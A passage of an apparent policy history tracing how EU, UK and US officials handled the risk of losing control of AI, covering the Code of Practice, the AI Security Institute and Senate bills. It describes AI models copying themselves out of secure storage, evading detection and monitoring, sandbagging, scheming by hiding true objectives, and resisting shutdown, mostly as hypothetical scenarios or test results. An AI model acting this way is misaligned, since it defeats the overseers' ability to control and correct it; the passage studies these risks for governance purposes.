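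Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and it can give these estimates in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

Now it must decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company sets its own tiers, which have to be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached:

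1. The model can carry out some of the steps needed to copy itself.
2. It can copy itself across a network with ordinary security.
3. It can do so and avoid detection for a week.

The model is in the second tier. The Code requires companies to define tiers by capability but only allows them to consider propensity, so the company must count the 30 successes in 100 but doesn't have to count the single unprompted copy. This rule is cautious in that a company can't excuse a dangerous ability by pointing out that the model rarely uses it. It also gives the list of propensities less influence on the final decision than its length suggests.

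The company decides that the risk is too high. It blocks large outgoing file transfers, adds a second program to monitor the model, gives access only to customers it has vetted, and repeats the assessment. If the risk were still unacceptable, the company could not release the model. The Code's examples of safety measures include defences against a model's ability to subvert the other measures.

When the risk is acceptable, the company sends the AI Office a report by the day of release. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions it would stop being acceptable, and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

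If the model later copies itself out of the company's secure storage, and the copying is a serious security breach, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. The company has ten days to report a death. Samwald and colleagues do not explain the shorter deadline, but a copy on an unknown server could spread while officials waited for the report.

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that leaving so much to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Tallinn company wrote its own scenarios and set its own tiers, and a competitor might have drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable elsewhere. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, makes the related argument that policymakers lack a shared and usable understanding of "what 'loss of control' concretely denotes".

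### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups and write the text. It selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Bengio chaired technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired governance.

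Bengio, who was now helping to write the rules, had signed both of the 2023 open letters. Another drafter, Markus Anderljung, was lead author on the July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation that had suggested a compute threshold.

Samwald's group was responsible for identifying risks, and all the chairs presented the drafts together, so we can't conclude that Bengio put loss of control into the Code. The recital already mentioned control and self-replication, so a different set of chairs would probably have included something on the subject. Specialists more likely influenced the details, such as the precautions against sandbagging, which few generalist officials would have thought of. The chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that runs until July 2030, so until then they need the AI Office's permission to reveal who proposed what.

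### Who had access to the drafters

Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting on the Code in September 2024. The chairs received 427 submissions before they started writing, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

The chairs also held a series of workshops only for companies that make general-purpose models. Other participants mostly met the chairs at four large online sessions, where only a few could speak, although anyone could ask for a separate meeting. In April 2025, the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave big technology companies privileged access. According to the European Commission, the chairs planned extra workshops in the last round of drafting for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models.

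There is a case for the separate workshops, since the Act invites providers to take part in drawing up a code and gives everyone else the lesser role of supporting the process. Only providers can sign the code, and they know their models best. These are also good reasons to want a record of what the companies asked for, but the chairs usually attributed changes to "stakeholders" without naming them.

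At least one change suited the companies. The second draft would have required them to publish edited versions of their frameworks and reports, a practice the chairs described as already common in the industry. The third draft required them to publish only what was necessary to assess and mitigate risks. The chairs explained that this was closer to the Act. The drafts don't show whether the workshops also influenced the change.

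Work on loss of control, by contrast, was compulsory in every version, so any attempt companies made to remove it in their workshops failed. The final definition of loss of control is also much more detailed than the single line in the first draft.

Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models, was one of the companies that objected in public. It had criticised the list of risks since the first draft and thought the third draft's four compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns and not to have to predict technology years ahead. It considered cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks.

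The chairs responded to the worry about small developers in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had assumed the chapter's duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They were concerned that the compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models. If the Commission follows this advice, it will answer part of Hugging Face's objection, but loss of control will be no easier to measure.

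### The dispute over discrimination

Civil-society groups complained instead that the third draft kept a speculative risk on the compulsory list while removing harms that people already suffer. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* noted that discrimination had moved to the optional list. CAIDP, a research group that belonged to three of the four working groups, thought the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe told Euronews (2025) that dealing with "the most serious fundamental rights risks would remain optional".

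The drafters said they had narrowed the list because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. They also said the risks they removed were serious but "better addressed" by the Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law and the EU's laws on digital services and markets.

CDT, Lazaro Cabrera's organisation, replied to both in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). On the first, it argued that the Act treats a model's reach, as well as its capabilities, as a source of systemic risk, and that Recital 110 itself mentions harmful bias and discrimination. It also cited research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If discrimination can get worse as models improve, it may meet even the drafters' narrow test.

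On the second, CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply only to some uses. Even then, the maker of a system has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information.
- Data protection law is relevant to models, but regulators still decide case by case whether it applies to a particular one.
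- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, which not every model provider runs.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The most serious gap is in the rules for AI systems. Suppose a small firm builds recruitment software on another company's model, and the model prefers applicants who write like graduates. The firm has to manage the risk of discrimination, but it can't retrain the model. The model's developer could retrain it, but might have decided that the risk is not systemic.

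Civil-society groups made a similar point in a joint letter that CDT published in March 2025. They had heard the explanation that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models. The April version, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), traces such risks to how companies train and fine-tune their models. The groups warned that including loss of control in the Code but omitting these risks could mislead providers about their duties.

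The drafters have the better argument on the wording of the Act. Hacker and colleagues read the Act in much the same way, although they regret the result. CDT is more convincing on the other laws, especially now that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the main protection the drafters cited.

It is less clear that loss of control displaced discrimination. Both risks were on the list in the first two drafts, and including one did not require removing the other. Discrimination was later removed under a narrower reading of the Act, while loss of control stayed. "Speculative" also became a less apt description of loss of control, since by November 2026 British MPs were citing agents that had broken out of test environments.

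Samwald and colleagues made some concessions on fundamental rights in the final text. Companies must now draw on non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they list possible risks, whereas the third draft had offered these only for "potential consideration". The final text also now lists disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. But companies still decide whether risks to these rights are systemic, while they must treat loss of control as a systemic risk.

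### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Aleph Alpha and Mistral also signed, though both had reportedly lobbied in 2023 against binding rules for models. Support for the tasks on loss of control was narrower than this number suggests, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk.

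Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter of the Code that covers uncontrollable models, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, but did not single out loss of control. The AI Office and the member states' AI Board judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025. A provider that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must demonstrate by other adequate means that it complies. It could try to do that without testing for loss of control, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that a risk mentioned in Recital 110 did not need assessing.

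## The United Kingdom: official warnings and a testing institute

The EU put loss of control into a recital and then into a code. The British government warned the public about it, hosted a summit on it and set up an institute to test models. It let companies decide whether the institute could test their models, and three years later Britain still has no law on frontier models.

### From a white paper to a warning

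In March 2023 the UK government planned no new AI law. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), proposed that existing regulators apply common principles, each in its own field. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces this approach to proposals from July 2022, when ministers already preferred guidance and codes of practice to central rules. The white paper did describe AI systems as autonomous, but mainly because autonomy makes it hard to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

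Seven months later, on 26 October, the prime minister discussed superintelligence in a speech at the Royal Society. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He then quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction, adding that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen.

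Sunak gave two reasons for acting anyway: the consequences would be very serious, and "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". The second reason relies on who is worried, and ControlAI later made the same argument to MPs.

Rishi Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead of concluding that Britain needed a law, he announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. Until then, only the companies had tested their own products, which he compared to "marking their own homework". He also had an economic reason to talk about safety, because he expected a reputation for safe AI to attract jobs and investment.

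### Who advised Sunak

Sunak had heard all summer from people who were worried about AI. On 24 May 2023 he met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and his office said afterwards that they had discussed risks including existential threats. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay against a race to "God-like AI", to chair a £100 million taskforce on frontier models. Another technology investor, Matt Clifford, helped prepare the summit. The taskforce's advisory board included Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Christiano had founded ARC, which had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

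The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the EU recital. The advisers had access, they arrived between the white paper and the speech, and Sunak cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act. But the company heads and the scientists were giving him much the same message in the same months, so the record does not show which of them persuaded him. He also had an assessment from the intelligence agencies, which he published with the speech.

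### What the discussion paper said about loss of control

The day before the speech, the UK government published its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. DSIT, the technology department, said that the paper did not represent government policy and that an expert panel had reviewed it. The reviewers included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI.

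The paper covers both passive and active loss of control. In the passive form, the officials expected people to hand more and more decisions to machines because machines are cheaper or make better decisions. They compared this to climate change, which has proved hard to stop even though many people recognise it.

To actively seek control, an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed when people resist. The disposition could come from a malicious user who gives the system the goal of preserving itself, or from a goal that the developers did not intend.

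The officials examined models' ability to manipulate people, hack and replicate themselves. They cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one view, and afterwards agreed with that view considerably more often. They also cited simple deception games in which models could keep up a consistent lie. No system could yet survive and copy itself on the internet without help, though agents could do some of the necessary tasks. The officials concluded that current abilities were "not sufficient to pose significant risks".

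They gave no probability for loss of control. They wrote that many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility and thought it could be permanent and catastrophic. They called the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The paper sets out its evidence and the disagreement about it, so the belief behind it is not informal. It also separates what a model can do from what it is disposed to do, a distinction the Bletchley Declaration did not make a week later. Sunak simplified the paper's account by combining the sceptics' view of how likely the danger was with the worried experts' view of how bad it would be, so his version sounded more settled than his officials'.

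The paper's glossary defines "autonomous" as able to operate, act or decide "without human oversight", a definition that a thermostat in an empty house would meet. Using the word therefore did not commit the government to any view about machines with goals, although readers who had just finished the pages on loss of control might well have thought it did.

### The politics of the Bletchley summit

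The organisers restricted the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 to the most advanced models and a few dangerous specialised ones. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, it would focus on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control was therefore one of two main topics, whereas the discussion paper had covered it alongside disinformation, unemployment and bias.

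Before the summit began, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harms that AI was already causing. Sunak also had to defend his invitation to China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier. Governments could agree to study a future loss of control without changing their current practices, while a discussion of discrimination or surveillance would have touched on those practices. Loss of control had its own session, listed in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023).

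Afterwards, the UK government reported that participants had found the potential harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Eight days earlier, its own officials had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed. Both descriptions can be right, since an unlikely danger may still need urgent study. But officials had again dropped a caveat when summarising, this time one from their own document.

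The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee soon complained that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should pay more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer the rules.

### Autonomy risks and the Seoul commitments

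In February 2024 the UK government published its response to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It sorted the risks of AI into societal harms, misuse and autonomy. Less than a year earlier, it had treated autonomy as a difficulty in assigning blame, not as a category of risk. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in the foreword that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better.

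In the meantime the government relied on promises from companies. Before Bletchley it had asked them to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) explains. It sought further commitments at the next summit, which it hosted with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

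Ministers at Seoul said in a separate statement that a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for example through deception or self-replication, could pose severe risks. This wording was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control, and closer to a description of control-seeking.

The companies could choose their own thresholds, as they later could under the EU's Code of Practice, but no law backed the Seoul promises. The lack of legal backing may have suited Meta, which signed at Seoul and later rejected the Code over legal uncertainty.

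### What the institute tested

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, listed loss of control among the subjects of the institute's tests. To study autonomy, the institute's staff give a model tools and a task, such as obtaining computing power or copying its own files to another machine, and record how much of the task it completes.

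In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The staff thought self-replication was still unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. Like ARC's test of GPT-4, the tests mainly measured capability, not propensity. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the government's thinking.

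The institute could test only what companies gave it. In May 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The MPs believed this broke the Bletchley agreement. WiredGov reported that the committee wanted the next government to name the developers publicly and to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

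### A new name and a narrower list

The Labour government elected in July 2024 changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He told the chair of the same committee that the new name suited the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

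In a written statement to Parliament, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle added that the team had "always focused on" these priorities and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's announcement that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

Kyle also gave no example of loss of control. All his examples concern what people might do with AI. They were only examples, and the institute continued to test for self-replication, so the change affected how ministers explained the institute more than its work on autonomy. Still, it suggests that in early 2025 ministers found it easier to justify spending by citing criminals and hostile states than by citing loss of control.

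### The International AI Safety Report

In his October 2023 speech, Sunak proposed an international panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to write a "State of AI Science" report. Governments accepted the idea at Bletchley, and the UK commissioned the report from Bengio, with staff support from the institute. About 30 countries nominated advisers, but the writers decided on the content. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. Kyle sent the final version to the select committee's chair on 29 January 2025, in a letter that began with the government's plan to use AI for growth (Kyle, 2025).

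The January 2025 report defines loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This definition is stricter than the one in the EU's Code of Practice. If a developer lost the ability to shut down a model and recovered it a day later, the incident would meet the Code's definition but probably not the report's.

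Like the discussion paper, the report covered both passive and active loss of control. Bengio and his colleagues wrote that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it.

This method gives legislators a fair account of the dispute but little help in settling it. A minister can quote the report in support of almost any policy. The report also does not show how many experts hold each view, so three positions can look equally common when they are not. It still influenced EU rules, as the Code of Practice cited the interim version in support of its list of risks.

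### The missing bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* summarised press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The government has not published such a bill.

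British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers first wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration, which opposed strict rules, and later preferred to wait for a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. Neither reason involved ministers changing their minds about whether models might escape control.

Ministers' statements in this period fit a government in no hurry. In a written answer to an MP in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that nearly all AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use". He gave the institute the job of gathering evidence. Regulating at the point of use works for a recruitment tool, but less well for a model that causes trouble inside the developer's laboratory, before it has any users.

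When the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI in January 2026, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, began her reply with its "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Narayan made a similar case in committee evidence published by UK Parliament, arguing that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it.

Parliament was not united around fear of losing control of AI either, and many supporters of a bill wanted it to address other harms. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one peer who wanted to put the white paper's principles into law spoke about labelling and the unpaid use of artists' work (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credited the government with important steps on national security and called for immediate action on discrimination,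 privacy and people's ability to obtain redress.

### Burnham's line in the sand

The government's tone changed in the autumn of 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In September a spokesperson said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later Narayan (2026) told MPs he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government still struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

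MPs were also losing patience with the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and then been offered a date when MPs would be away. In October the committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened a new inquiry into AI security risks. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, and immediately afterwards put their evidence to four AI companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

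On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read out parts of a letter from the institute, whose staff believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They were particularly concerned about companies using AI to build their next models. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

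The letter only partly explains Burnham's position, because it is dated 29 November and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. He told the MPs that his statement also came from conversations with other leaders and with the companies, some of whose people had told him that "intervention is needed". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November. Both had also met Sunak in May 2023.

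Burnham's concern differed from the one in the Seoul statement. He and the passages he read out described development moving so fast, and with so little human involvement, that people could not keep up, which would be a loss of control even if no model sought it. They did not describe a model that deceives people or resists shutdown.

He proposed four principles for an international agreement. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He did not promise a law, and according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants common international safeguards before any dedicated AI legislation at home.

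A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said more bluntly that dealing with AI's risks was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching them disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a legal duty to have frontier models tested independently before release, and feared that regulation could leave Britain without access to the most advanced models. That same week the head of the intelligence service MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

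Ministers are seeking some powers by another route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October they added a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Until Parliament passes the bill, testing remains voluntary. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including that there is no legal right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

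### An institute before a law

Britain probably didn't need the belief that people might lose control of AI to set up an institute. Worries about weapons and hacking would have justified one, and Kyle used them to justify it in 2025. The belief matters more for explaining what the institute worked on, because without it there would have been little reason to spend years measuring whether models can copy themselves.

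Britain improved its evidence by starting with an institute. Sunak had relied largely on the worries of eminent people, whereas Burnham could quote an assessment by government employees who had tested frontier models. He credited Sunak with creating the body that wrote it. The British belief in loss of control therefore has more evidence on the public record than the EU's had when legislators wrote Recital 110, even though only the EU turned its belief into law.

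The institute depends on the companies it examines for access to their models. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. In 2023 Sunak argued against a law on the grounds that the government understood too little about AI. The institute has since supplied some of that understanding, but protecting its access to models has become an argument against a law.

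The argument is weaker than it looks because it treats two kinds of access as one. Companies sell models to British customers and would lose revenue by withdrawing them. They give the institute's testers early access voluntarily, and would lose little by ending it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain, and those terms could include early access for testers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires outside evaluation in most cases, and stayed in the European market. Britain is a much smaller market, however, so a company would lose less by leaving it.

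## The US federal government: hearings, an executive order and bills

Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, called the hearing the first in a series that would "write the rules of AI". Members of Congress have since drafted several bills about models that escape or deceive people, but none had become law by early December 2026. President Biden addressed such models in an executive order, which his successor revoked within 15 months.

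### "A tool, not a creature"

Altman told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Later that morning he recommended testing whether a new model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and move its own files off the developer's computers. The two remarks are compatible, because GPT-4 had been unable to do this in a similar test and Altman was proposing rules for more capable models.

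Senator John Kennedy, whose question prompted this advice, asked the witnesses to assume that "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" might use AI, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Altman said he would write safety standards to deal with this. Although Kennedy had asked about reckless people, Altman's example was self-replication, which concerns models escaping. Two months later, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would pay attention to self-replication. Altman was already recommending this in Washington that spring, though the exchange with Kennedy doesn't prove that he proposed that item.

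Blumenthal read out Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He seems not to have been thinking of runaway machines yet. Altman responded about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, pointed out that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear. When pressed, Altman said only that the technology could cause significant harm "a lot of different ways".

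Marcus was frightened by Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. He objected that such a program could create security holes, which it could do without aims of its own.

Altman also told the senators how they might decide which models to license. He thought a threshold of training compute would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. He gave no number for compute. The paper that suggested 10^26 operations came out in July, about two months after the head of the leading AI company had recommended the method to legislators.

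### Blumenthal's "science fiction image"

By 25 July, when Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal was talking at length about loss of control. In the transcript of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says that what "rivets" the attention of people he talks to is the "science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". He told the witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced such fears. He wanted a new agency to develop countermeasures, for instance against a device "programmed to resist any turning off".

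Blumenthal described more openly than any other official in this history how fiction and expert testimony had combined. He attributed the image to the public but also adopted it, and he credited the scientists with making it respectable. His example was a device that somebody had programmed to resist shutdown, which is a badly designed product, whereas the scientists feared that a system might resist without anyone asking it to.

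Russell explained that this could happen when a developer gives a system an objective that leaves something out and the system pursues it literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. His example was social media software trained to maximise clicks, which learned to manipulate its users. With language models, he said, nobody knows what the objectives are, and the models probably absorb human goals by imitating people. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he framed the problem as how to "maintain power, forever" over entities more powerful than ourselves. He proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves.

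Bengio warned of "loss of control of superhuman AIs" and wanted research into defences against rogue systems. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but did not explain at the hearing how he calculated this. Amodei, who was more cautious about timing, expected AI to help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and put autonomous replication at "some unspecified period after that".

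Blumenthal merged these warnings when he imagined an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", or decide by itself to poison Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that they had described such things in their testimony. But Amodei had described biological attacks by people using AI, and Blumenthal turned that warning about misuse into one about AI acting on its own plans.

He also treated safety tests as evidence of danger, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested their models for self-replication, so "apparently you share the concern that these systems may get out of control". Neither he nor Amodei mentioned that GPT-4 had failed to replicate itself. Amodei said that programs like Auto-GPT were "not particularly effective" yet, and he agreed that the government needed a way to recall a model that had passed safety tests but turned out to be unsafe.

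Few of Blumenthal's colleagues took up the subject. Amy Klobuchar asked mainly about elections and fraud, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' income. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, thought the "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI. Blumenthal's and Hawley's offices also emphasized different concerns in their publicity. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* opens with Blumenthal's warning to "beware of what it will do", whereas *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), about the May hearing, leads with elections and company liability. If one senator did most of the talking about loss of control, that would help explain why Leach did not find it to be a main theme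 of the hearings she studied.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 created the category "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

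People usually read the last example as describing a model that deceives its overseers, but the wording is broader. A trader who used a model to hide forbidden deals from the bank's compliance department would also be evading human oversight through deception. The definition concerns how well a model can perform a task and does not imply that it would deceive anyone unprompted. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

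Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train such models, how they protected the finished models from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, they had to include the results of any tests they had done on a short list of dangers, one of which was "self-replication or propagation". This item, which the companies had accepted in July, became part of a binding reporting duty on the same day that the G7 published it in a voluntary code. The duty was still light, since a company did not have to withhold a model that did badly on the tests.

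The order also set a temporary rule for who had to report. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Biden's officials lowered the threshold a thousandfold for biology because they thought smaller models could be dangerous there. They made no similar adjustment for deception or autonomy, so the phrase about evading control did not affect which companies the temporary rule covered.

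The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", without addressing whether a model could deceive anyone.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and a model's "true objectives"

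Hawley and Blumenthal used much stronger language in a bill they introduced on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It has the same compute threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by seven kinds of behaviour, which assume very different things about a model. A system meets the definition if it breaks a rule set by its operators or works beyond the scope they intended. Much ordinary faulty software would do one or the other without trying to escape control. A coding agent that changes a safety setting without permission would also qualify, even if it mistook the setting for a bug. Only the items covering a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended"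 and one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" come close to describing control-seeking. The last item covers other unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity", which suggests that the sponsors had catastrophes in mind, but the first six set no minimum level of harm.

A separate definition of "scheming behavior" makes a much stronger assumption, that an AI system can have true objectives. It covers behaviour by a system to deceive its designers or operators, including by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice avoided this assumption by defining deception in terms of the false beliefs it produces in people.

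The wording probably comes from Apollo Research's December 2024 paper on scheming, which ControlAI's adviser used when briefing British politicians. The paper describes AI agents that pursue misaligned goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". The bill's phrase differs only in the pronoun, and the bill came out more than nine months later. This is some of the best evidence that researchers influenced the language of an American bill, although no public document shows who passed the phrase to the senators' staff.

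The bill also defines artificial intelligence in an older way that does not fit well with this, as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", the phrase in the U.S. Code. Read literally, this definition might exclude a system with goals that no human defined. A court would surely look for a way round this, for example by treating the developer's training objective as the human-defined one, but the clash suggests that the sponsors added a new theory of machines to an old definition.

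Their definition of artificial superintelligence has a different flaw in that it makes danger a requirement. The system must be able to work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". A system that outperformed everyone but posed no such risk would therefore not count as superintelligent.

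The bill reflects both sponsors' earlier concerns. In 2023 Blumenthal had worried about a machine that resisted being turned off, and two of the bill's definitions mention shutdown. Hawley had made workers his first priority, and the bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes the erosion of "healthy labor markets". Blumenthal's persistence suggests that he sincerely believes humans could lose control of AI.

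The bill would require a developer to hand over code, training data and the model itself if the Energy Department asked. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part in the programme, would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the model would not have to pass the tests. The department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules and, if superintelligence seemed likely, on options that include "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. So although the bill's definitions assume that models might scheme, its sponsors want the government to find out how likely this is.

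### The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026

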